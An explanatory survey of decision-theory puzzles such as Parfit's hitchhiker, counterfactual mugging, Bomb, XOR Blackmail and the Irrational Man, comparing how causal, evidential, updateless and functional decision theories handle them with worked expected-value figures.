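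Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, the fare is $1,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. Someone who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and someone who would not can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. In the desert, she therefore has good reason to want to be someone who would pay. Once she reaches the city, she is safe whatever she does, so refusing has a U-value $1,000 higher than paying. Its V-value is also $1,000 higher, because she already knows that the driver rescued her and paying would give her no further evidence of it. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, so a driver who can tell that she follows either theory will probably leave her in the desert.

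### Transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem works in the same way if the agent can see into both boxes. Gibbard and Harper described a version in which she learns what the large box contains before she decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. If the predictor fills the large box whenever he expects her to take it alone, an agent who plans to take both boxes if it is full, and only the large one if it is empty, will prove him wrong whatever he does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having him predict only what she would do if she saw that the large box was full. He puts the million in if he expects that she would then leave the $1,000.

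An agent who sees the million can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and one who sees an empty box can have nothing or $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes either way. So does EDT, because her choice can't give her evidence about what is in a box she has already looked into. Evidentialists who ask two-boxers why they aren't rich can therefore be asked the same question. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who always takes both boxes averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One who leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million and takes it otherwise averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

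Before the prediction, a follower of either theory would gladly bind herself to leave the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she could do equally well without binding herself, if she acted as she would have bound herself to act.

### Paying for something that did not happen

*Counterfactual mugging* is a harder case for that idea. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on heads. She knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

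Before the toss, a disposition to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a disposition to refuse has an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying only costs her $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

The case for paying is weaker in counterfactual mugging than in Parfit's hitchhiker. A passenger who pays the driver is usually alive because she is the sort of person who pays, and an agent who leaves the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem usually has $1 million in front of her. But a person who pays the mugger knows she will get nothing for her $100, because she would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way.

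### Choosing a policy

A theory that recommends paying the driver and the mugger must rank policies rather than single acts, using the credences the agent had before she learned how things turned out. Such theories are called *updateless*. MacDermott and colleagues explain why both changes are necessary. If an agent compares policies only after she sees the million, taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better, because she is already sure that the box is full.

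Updateless agents can still act on evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He argues that if she must choose by her original credences, she will have to order avocado. A commenter on the essay replied that a policy can take account of what she learns. By her original credences, "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "order avocado whatever happens". Updateless theory therefore gives the usual advice in most situations. It gives different advice when what she would do in one situation affects what she gets in another, as it does with the mugger.

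A harder problem is where the starting credences come from. Christopher Meacham's 2010 version uses the credences an agent would have before she had any evidence. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) considers a prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. If the agent reasons causally, binding herself to take one box helps only if she does it before then. She would need a credence that it is not yet that time, and it is hard to say what this should be for someone with no evidence.

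### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, avoid the question of timing by treating a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and goals and returns an action. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Several people or machines can compute the same function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection *subjunctive dependence*. They think it also holds between an agent and a good predictor, who must have some kind of model of how she decides.

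*Functional decision theory* (FDT) can use a formula like those for U and V, with different weights:

F(a) = Σ C(k supposing that her procedure outputs a) × v(a, k)

In Newcomb's problem, supposing a different output also changes the prediction, so F gives the same figures as V, and taking one box scores higher. In the smoking lesion, the gene does not model anyone's decisions, so supposing a different output leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, and smoking scores 1 higher, as it does by U. FDT also recommends not paying in XOR Blackmail, where the recipient gets a letter designed to exploit evidentialists.

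Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a causal theorist should see a difference between the predictor and the gene. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor examined her, but she would see no reason to bind herself not to smoke before any cancer developed. They also deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor who paid only people who pick the alphabetically first option because it comes first would reward a poor way of choosing, but Newcomb's predictor pays for the act he foresees, however the agent arrives at it.

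FDT combines this kind of dependence with updatelessness, and MacDermott and colleagues separate the two to show what each contributes. The last column of this table covers a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Confess |
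| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |

Updatelessness alone is enough to make a causal theorist take one box in the transparent boxes problem, because her policy causes the prediction. But she still confesses in a prisoner's dilemma against her copy, because her policy doesn't cause the copy to do anything.

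### The toxin puzzle

In Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983), the reward is for an intention instead of a predicted act. A billionaire will pay a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in her account hours before the time comes. She can foresee that she will then have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that a rational person could not form the intention. David Gauthier thought that she could, and that she should then drink the toxin, because drinking is part of the best plan she can sincerely adopt.

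Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, tries to reach Gauthier's conclusion within causal decision theory. Causal theorists' diagrams usually show an act and its effects but leave out the decision that produces the act, so Spohn adds it. If the woman decides before midnight to drink, her decision causes the billionaire's test to detect the intention and causes her to drink the next day. Deciding to drink therefore causes her to get the money and a day's illness, while deciding not to drink causes neither, so deciding to drink is better by ordinary causal standards. If Spohn then removes the decision from the diagram, he has to draw an arrow from the drinking back to the earlier test. The arrow means only that both events have the same cause, not that drinking changes the past.

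Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells had assumed that some further factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, but Spohn suggests that the decision itself influences the prediction. Suppose a desire to smoke caused cancer directly, rather than through smoking or a gene. A rational person would then try not to have the desire, and causal theorists could agree. Likewise, if deciding on one box makes the predictor fill it, a causal theorist should decide on one box.

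On Spohn's view, someone who has really decided to drink the toxin refuses to reconsider, even though not drinking it would now be better for her. Bales's rule about reconsidering intentions would support her refusal, since she had a million dollars at stake when she decided and has only a day's illness at stake now. An earlier decision is harder to defend in Newcomb's problem, where people usually start deliberating once they are in front of the boxes. Spohn answers that a rational person may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating, much as she has long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The account fits the hitchhiker better, because she can make up her mind in the desert.

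### Bomb

MacAskill designed *Bomb* to show where policy-based reasoning leads. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left is free but contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right. If the simulation chose Left, the predictor put nothing there. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her, and will never face a predictor again.

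CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100, while FDT recommends Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left leads to death only if the predictor makes a mistake, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless dying is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. But the agent can see the bomb, so she knows what each option will bring. MacAskill proposes a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that someone who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the one with the highest payoff for her. He thinks every plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and that FDT's advice here is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

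One reply is that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so an agent who sees a bomb can infer that this is the predictor's one mistake. Updateless theory then also recommends Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) closes this gap by stipulating that the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

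Defenders of FDT mostly accept the verdict. The commenter who discussed the sandwiches argued that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it. The predictor's failure rate is part of that account, and an agent who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that anyone who grants that agent and predictor depend on the same procedure must take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Bomb relies on the same dependence. But unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, the agent in Bomb knows what is in the box, and she has to give up her life for the sake of situations she knows she isn't in.

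The difficulty also does not depend on the tiny failure rate. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg.

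Schwarz raises a less gruesome case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer will reveal a secret that would ruin a man unless the man pays him $1. The man will never be in such a position again, so refusing would not deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers who can predict people tend to leave refusers alone. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't change that. He concedes that he can't prove FDT wrong here from premises his opponents would accept.

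His *Procreation* case uses the argument about winnings against FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal theorist would.

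### Which correlations count

These verdicts all assume that there is a fact about what else would change if the agent's procedure had a different output. MacAskill doubts this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two machines compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. The physical facts do not decide between these descriptions. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation, it is unclear whether FDT recommends one box or two.

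MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that a predictor goes by nationality alone. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Imagine a series of predictors, each using a slightly more sophisticated method than the last, ending with one that simulates the agent in full. At some point in the series, a tiny change must switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could make this difference, especially as the original argument for one-boxing contained no mention of how the predictor worked.

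Schwarz's complaint is about the supposition itself. If a function in fact returns "two boxes", it is mathematically impossible for it to return "one box". Mathematicians do reason from impossible assumptions, but they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything at all follows from a contradiction. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is at least possible. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together. (An agent that can prove things about its own program runs into further logical trouble.)

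The gap affects their own examples. In the Psychopath Button, they assume that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways, so Paul's procedure determines whether he is one. Under FDT, he should therefore not press. They accept that the case can be modelled in other ways, and if psychopathy were more like the smoker's gene, Paul's procedure would have no influence on it.

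### The pragmatic reply

In 2026 a defender of FDT proposed a "pragmatic" version that avoids impossible suppositions. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation. She then looks for a match between her own decision process and something else in the world, using the ordinary methods for judging whether two programs do the same job, such as comparing their code or testing them on many inputs. She acts on the match if doing so would bring her more than CDT's option, allowing for the chance that the match is not real.

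The two calculators match on this account because a simple relabelling turns one's answers into the other's, whatever their makers meant by the minus sign. The agent also accepts that her choice will switch at some point as predictors improve. She takes both boxes if the predictor bases predictions on nationality, since she finds nothing to exploit, but takes one if the predictor simulates her. If she could tell whether she was in the simulation, she would take one box there and both in reality.

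This makes the sudden switch less troubling than MacAskill suggests. Let q be her credence that the match is real, and suppose she expects an empty box if it is not. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth about $1,000, so she switches when q passes 0.001. At that point the options are almost equally good, and EDT has a similar threshold. The proposal is less convincing about which matches she may exploit. It excludes a gene because nobody has seen a gene change with a person's decision, but the same reason would exclude a finished simulation.

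The same author argues that predictors like the one in Bomb turn a decision into a game. Newcomb's original predictor only needs to know what the agent will do. The driver, the mugger and the predictor who left the note need to know what she would do in a situation that might never arise, and they respond to it as another player would. Bomb then resembles ransomware. Criminals who can tell which companies would pay attack only those, so a company that never pays is nearly always safe. If they misjudge it once, it suffers a large loss under a policy that has otherwise served it well. On this view, critics are judging the one bad case while defenders are judging the policy, and the word "rational" does not settle who is right.

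The comparison is useful, but it doesn't favour FDT. Game theorists have long asked whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter. The standard answer is no, which is why people may not believe a threat from someone they know to be rational. The company's policy is also attractive in practice because the company will face other criminals, whereas the agent in Bomb will never face another predictor.

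### Whether success can rank the theories

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT largely by claiming that its agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on who is being compared. Among people who are already being blackmailed, or already looking at a full box, causal theorists do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed and how often they find the box full. An engineer designing an agent might care about that, but Schwarz thinks she could get most of the benefit by building a causal theorist with different desires. For example, an agent too proud to give in to blackmail has a causal reason to refuse, and an agent who cares about her twin has a causal reason to stay silent.

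MacAskill takes the familiar causal view that paying the driver can be irrational even when it is best to be the kind of person who pays. He adds that the best way to make decisions depends on the world one lives in, and that no real person could keep up any of these theories' calculations all day.

Greene thinks we can rank decision theories by their success if we are clear about what we are testing. He compares testing them to a drug trial, in which researchers vary the treatment and hold everything else fixed. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always does better, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If we vary the agent's decision theory, the prediction varies with it, and theories that recommend taking one box do better in both versions. Neither test supports giving up smoking, since neither the act nor the theory affects the gene. Greene prefers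 the second test, because it would be odd if being rational were a handicap. He excludes cases that punish people for holding a particular theory, just as we wouldn't judge a flu drug less effective because someone poisoned the patients who took it.

This test favours FDT less than it first appears to. Greene holds that an agent's decision theory could not have influenced a prediction made before she was born, so the test must hold that prediction fixed. If Bomb's predictor died before the agent was born, then, a theory that recommends Left gets no credit for the cases in which there is no bomb. The same applies to the father's choice in Procreation. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test.

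He also criticizes earlier theories that aimed at success. Gauthier first proposed following any plan that was best at some earlier time, but did not say which time. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps the resolutions she has actually made, which doesn't help someone who hears of the prediction only when she reaches the boxes.

Gauthier later adopted a narrower rule, under which a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. Greene objects that this rule succeeds with promises but fails with threats. Yet it fits many people's intuitions about these cases better than either CDT or FDT. Under this rule, the hitchhiker should pay, since otherwise she would still be in the desert, and the woman with the toxin should drink it. The agent whose coin landed heads should keep her $100, and the agent in front of the bomb should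 take Right. But a person who follows the rule will also pay the blackmailer, and a blackmailer who can predict this will target her.

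## XOR Blackmail and other cases against evidential decision theory

In *XOR Blackmail*, EDT recommends paying the sender even though, unlike an ordinary blackmailer, he doesn't threaten to do anything if he isn't paid. The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), in which an AI researcher asks for $100 million and the bad news is a possible scandal. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the bad news is about termites and the sums are smaller.

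A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that he sends it if exactly one of these statements is true, and otherwise sends nothing:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
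- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

("XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "one or the other but not both".) Suppose that his predictions are never wrong.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The letter arrives. If she pays, she can be sure that the house is sound, and if she refuses, she can be sure that it has termites. So V(pay) is −1,000 and V(refuse) is −1,000,000, and EDT recommends paying. For CDT, let t be her credence in termites now that she has the letter. Then:

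U(pay) = −1,000,000 × t − 1,000

U(refuse) = −1,000,000 × t

Refusing is $1,000 better whatever t is, because paying does nothing to the house.

Now compare the two policies before any letter arrives, with a 1% chance of termites:

Average loss of a payer = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Average loss of a refuser = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Payers and refusers have termites equally often, but payers get the letter only when their house is sound (99% of the time), and refusers get it only when they have termites (1% of the time). Payers therefore spend $990 more on average, and all they get for it is more letters indicating that their house is sound.

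Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so an evidentialist can defend paying on the grounds that payers end up richer. But refusers can use the same argument against her, because among everyone who has heard the rumour, people who would refuse end up richer on average than people who would pay.

Evidential decision theory recommends paying even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is right 99% of the time, someone who gets the letter and refuses to pay has an even chance of having termites, so V(refuse) is −$500,000, while V(pay) is about −$1,100.

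### Managing the news

Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, and Soares and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports the charge better than the smoking lesion does. The smoking lesion requires a smoker who is unsure of her own desires, and the tickle defence can remove the conflict by letting her notice them. In XOR Blackmail, the homeowner pays even if she knows her beliefs and desires perfectly. The predictor connects her choice to the termites by sending the letter only in certain combinations of circumstances, so the connection doesn't depend on a gene or urge.

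This is right if he is never wrong, because her refusal would then prove that he predicted it. It is less clearly right if he is fallible and predicts from the homeowner's inclinations. If she knew everything he had read, she could work out what he probably predicted, and then infer from the letter how likely termites were. Going against her inclination would give her no further evidence, so EDT would recommend keeping the $1,000. In that version the tickle defence works as well as it does in Newcomb's problem, where it leads to taking both boxes.

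Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification can't help the evidentialist, because she pays even if she knows that she will pay. That is true of plain EDT, but Jeffrey's ratification test, as Skyrms formulated it, compares U-values, and only refusing passes.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis's charge but think Newcomb's problem cannot establish it. Functional decision theory also recommends taking only one box, for reasons unrelated to welcome news. They count XOR Blackmail as some support for the charge. Their own case, *Torture*, needs no unusual predictor.

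John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before that, he spends two rounds in a cell, and they erase his memory of the first before the second begins. In each round a light flashes either red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. He is certain that he decides the same way every time. One light is bright and the other dim, in random order, so he never has the same experience twice. He now sees a dim red light.

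If he is someone who doesn't pay, he had a 90% chance of seeing a dim red light given tails and a 10% chance given heads, so his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, the rigged device raises those chances to 94.5% and 14.5%. Then:

C(torture given that he pays) = 0.945 ÷ (0.945 + 0.145) = 0.867

EDT therefore recommends paying, as long as John would give up a dollar or two for a 3-point drop in the risk of torture. But captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Paying only adds false alarms, which make each red light weaker evidence of torture.

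Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. It would be silly to pay for extra, baseless warnings so that a warning was no longer such bad news. EDT wouldn't recommend buying them in advance, but it would recommend a payment now that was evidence of having bought them. Isaacs and Levinstein also point out that the tickle defence doesn't help John, because the payment itself rigs the light, whatever feelings led to it, and his payment now is evidence of a payment in the other round.

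Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommended taking a pill to make oneself believe that all was well, and EDT does not recommend this. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that distinction but still think paying is foolish.

### Wells on equal opportunity

Causal theorists usually explain the one-boxers' wealth by saying that the predictor gave them a better opportunity. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that this defence is not open to anyone who accepts the usual claim about Frankfurt cases. In these cases, a man acts on his own decision while a hidden onlooker stands ready to make him do the same thing if he wavers, and the usual claim is that the onlooker deprives him of opportunities.

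Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the defence and looks for a case where opportunities are equal and evidentialists still end up poorer. He starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look into the opaque box or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist knows that she will take both boxes if she looks. With a 90% accurate predictor, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. This is strange, but if the fee is small, she still ends up much richer than a causal theorist.

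In *Newcomb Coin Toss*, she ends up poorer. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying it would normally be absurd, but there is also a light. After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy it and sets the light accordingly:

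| | He predicted taking it free | He predicted buying |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

She may look at the light before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 not to see it. Suppose that the predictor is never wrong, and that she sees the light on. If she buys, he must have predicted it, and the box must contain the cheque, so V(buy) is 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000. If she takes the box free, the chance of a cheque is only two thirds, because the light would also have been on half the time with an invoice. So V(take free) is 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 = 2,667. The other figures follow in the same way:

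| | V(take free) | V(buy) |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |
| Has not looked | $1,000 | −$2,000 |

An evidentialist who looks will buy the box whatever she sees. Yet before she looks, buying is no evidence at all about the contents, and she hopes she won't do it. Buying wins in both of the first two rows and loses in the third because buyers see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box free see it on three quarters of the time. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

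She can foresee that looking would cost her $2,000 on average, so she pays the $2,000 fee instead, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The same fair coin determines what is in the box for both of them. Wells gets the same choices with a 99% accurate predictor.

The tickle defence would help if the evidentialist knew whatever the predictor had detected in her, since buying would then give her no new evidence about the cheque. But an evidentialist with that much self-knowledge also takes both of Newcomb's boxes, so she cannot cite winning the million as an advantage of her theory.

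### Comparing people with the same beliefs

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described any one decision problem in which evidentialists do worse, because the two agents expect different things of themselves. A causal theorist who expected to follow EDT after seeing the light would pay the fee too, and an evidentialist who expected to take the box free would not. Once the light is visible, whether it is on or off, people who buy the box do better on average than people who take it free. Ahmed finds four decision problems in Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well in each. He also describes another case in which causal theorists have equal opportunities and end up poorer.

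Isaacs and Levinstein agree that Wells's agents face different problems. Weatherson thinks this objection proves too much, because it would also apply to Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer a full one. An evidentialist could answer that two people can start Newcomb's problem with the same credences, which then diverge only because they choose differently. Wells's agents already have different credences at the first step, about a choice neither has yet made.

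Weatherson's own case is meant to avoid this dispute. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A predictor who hasn't seen the coin hears her and guesses how it landed. He wants only to guess correctly, and before the game he reliably predicts what she would say for each result. If her word tells him nothing, or surprises him, he tosses a coin of his own to make his guess. Her payoffs are:

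| | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads everyone will say "Up", and the predictor knows it. The theories disagree only about tails, where her average payoffs are:

| | He predicted "Up" on tails | He predicted "Down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
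| Says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

EDT recommends "Down", since 44 is more than 34. But if she says "Down" on tails, saying "Up" on heads reveals how the coin landed, and she gets 40 instead of a chance at 400. Her overall average is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 44 = 42. Gallow's version of graded ratifiability recommends "Up", because "Up" beats "Down" by 12 on the supposition that she says "Up", while "Down" beats "Up" by only 4 on the supposition that she says "Down". If she always says "Up", the predictor can't tell from her answer how the coin landed, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

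Other causal theories recommend "Down" on tails or allow either word. Weatherson is criticizing the argument from winnings, not defending Gallow's theory. If the 400 were below 60, EDT would have the higher average, although neither theory's recommendation on tails depends on that number. Since critics can find such cases against almost any theory, he thinks an evidentialist cannot consistently rely on Newcomb's problem.

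She can still reply that his averages mix people with different evidence. Among choosers who have seen tails, those who say "Down" get 44 and those who say "Up" average 34. Ahmed and Huw Price made a similar reply to Arntzenius, who had described bets on baseball games that the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent hears any prediction, EDT recommends the Yankees. A perfect predictor then tells her whether her bet will win, and whichever she hears, EDT recommends the Red Sox. People who always bet on the Red Sox lose 70 cents a game on average, while people who always bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents. But Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors among people told that they will win, and also among people told that they will lose.

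This reply is consistent, and it also applies to XOR Blackmail and Newcomb Coin Toss. It applies to Torture too, since a smaller share of the payers' dim red lights lead to torture. But payers achieve that smaller share by producing more red lights, which is a reason to distrust the reply. The reply also gives a causal theorist no new reason to change her mind because, as Wells points out, the average return on an option, given the agent's evidence, is its V-value.

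### Changing what one ought to do

Wells raises a different objection in *Evidence and Rationalization* that doesn't depend on anyone losing money. A student ought to study for a test tomorrow but doesn't want to. She could drink a bottle of mouthwash, after which she ought to go to hospital instead, but drinking it would be irrational. She could look up how past students fared and might learn that studying makes no difference, but she can't count on that. Wells thinks she cannot rationally do anything that she is certain will make it permissible not to study, because otherwise she could choose what rationality required of her.

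He argues that EDT allows something very similar in the *Switch Problem*. A fair coin has determined which of two boxes, A or B, contains $100. Sue may take either box, and may first look at a red switch or a green switch, but not both. A predictor has set the switches by a rule that depends on the contents, his forecast of her choice and a further coin toss. If he predicted A, there is a one-in-four chance that red is on, and then the money is in A. If he predicted B, there is a three-in-four chance that red is on, and then the money is in B two thirds of the time. The rule for green is the same with the boxes exchanged. If he is never wrong, the V-values are:

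| | V(take A) | V(take B) |
|---|---|---|
| Red is on | 100 | 66.67 |
| Red is off | 33.33 | 0 |
| Green is on | 66.67 | 100 |
| Green is off | 0 | 33.33 |

If Sue looks at the red switch, EDT will require her to take box A whatever she sees, and if she looks at the green switch, it will require her to take box B. At the start, taking A, taking B and looking at either switch are all worth 50, so EDT permits all four. She can therefore choose which box EDT will require her to take by choosing which switch to look at. Under CDT, if she thinks she is equally likely to take either box, both are worth 50 whatever she sees. If she thinks she is more likely to take one of them, CDT's advice may change when she looks, but she can't be certain in advance which way it will change.

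Wells imagines that Sue shares her winnings with a duplicate who speaks another language. Sue looks at red while the duplicate looks at green. They want the same money and reason in the same way, but they will disagree about which box to take, and both could have predicted which box each would favor.

The example doesn't quite match the student's situation, because both boxes are initially permissible. Wells adds a one-cent prize for looking, which makes it impermissible to take a box straight away, but the boxes are still equally good at first. He leaves open whether anyone can construct an exact match, and says he has no general proof that such manipulation is impossible. The charge is also milder than the others, because Sue expects $50 whatever she does.

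### Planning ahead

An evidentialist may answer that she would avoid all these results if she could settle her choices in advance. Before the letter comes, EDT favours committing to refuse, by a margin of $990. It also favours committing to take Wells's box free after looking at the light, to say "Up" every time in Weatherson's game, and never to pay John's captors. Sue could commit to either box after looking at either switch, since every such plan is worth 50.

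Wells does not think this excuses her in Newcomb Coin Toss. Causal theorists can't bind themselves there either, yet they come out $2,000 ahead, so a shared inability cannot explain the difference. The excuse would be better in a case where followers of every theory had to bind themselves to avoid a bad result.

She could instead act on the best plan without having bound herself to it, as updateless EDT recommends. This would handle every case in this section, including John's, which the tickle defence cannot handle. But she would no longer be basing her choice on her current beliefs, and under the same rule she would leave $1,000 in a transparent box and give $100 to the counterfactual mugger.

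## The Irrational Man, where the reward depends on choosing irrationally

Lewis thought that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, although the predictor's rule is stated only in terms of how many boxes they take. In the *Irrational Man*, the reward is explicitly for irrationality. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) develops the case from an idea of G. Schwartz's. Mr Z. offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each and lets him take either the left box alone or both. He also says he will pay Adam another $100 if Adam acts irrationally. Adam is certain that Mr Z. reasons perfectly, knows everything relevant and keeps his word.

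| | Adam's choice is irrational | Adam's choice is rational |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | $110 | $10 |
| Take both boxes | $120 | $20 |

Taking both pays Adam $10 more in each column, but it does not dominate, because the columns are not states independent of his choice. Whether his choice is irrational depends on what he chooses and why.

Without the promise, Adam should obviously take both boxes. Taking one therefore looks irrational, and he can expect $110 from it. But if he expects $110 from one box and only $20 from two, it is rational to take one, so he will not get the bonus. Taking both now looks irrational because it means passing up $110, so he can expect $120 from it. But taking both to get $120 would also be rational, and he would again lose the bonus. Whichever he chooses, he will immediately think the other option would have been better. The man in Damascus has the same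 trouble because Death foresaw his choice, but Adam's trouble arises without anyone needing to foresee what he will choose.

The loop does not depend on a controversial idea of rationality. Gaifman calls a choice irrational if the agent believes that some alternative is better. A stricter standard counts a choice as rational only if the agent believes that no alternative is better. On both standards, someone who picks an option because he expects it to earn him $100 more than the alternative is choosing rationally.

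### The Liar and the strengthened Liar

Gaifman compares the promise to the *Liar*, the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. One response is to classify it as neither true nor false. But this fails for "This sentence is not true", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, which seems to make this one true. Bas van Fraassen called this objection the *strengthened Liar*.

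Adam can try a similar response. He notices that no rational choice will earn him the bonus, so he decides to ignore the promise and take both boxes, because $20 is more than $10. But if taking both is now the only rational choice, taking one would be irrational and could get him $110, which puts him back in the loop.

Someone suggested to Gaifman that Adam should toss a coin, since he can't tell which option is better. But if tossing a coin is rational, it doesn't earn the bonus either. It would bring him $15 on average, so he would do better to take both boxes.

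Gaifman argues that the strengthened Liar sentence has no conditions under which it would be true, because we would have to know whether it is true before we could find out whether it is true. The argument that it must be true after all fails because the sentence cannot be evaluated like an ordinary one. Likewise, Adam cannot work out what a choice would pay without first knowing whether it is rational, and he cannot tell whether it is rational without first knowing what it would pay. The promise therefore cannot give him a reason for or against any choice, so he should take both boxes for the $20. When he later notices that taking one box would be irrational, he still is not entitled to infer that it would earn him $100.

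The promise is meaningful to everyone but Adam. Once he has acted, an onlooker can ask whether he believed he was doing the best he could. If he took one box on a whim while believing two were better, Mr Z. owes him $100, and Adam will probably be surprised to get it. Gaifman compares this to G. E. Moore's puzzle, in which anyone but Moore can coherently say that there is a finch in the garden and Moore doesn't believe it.

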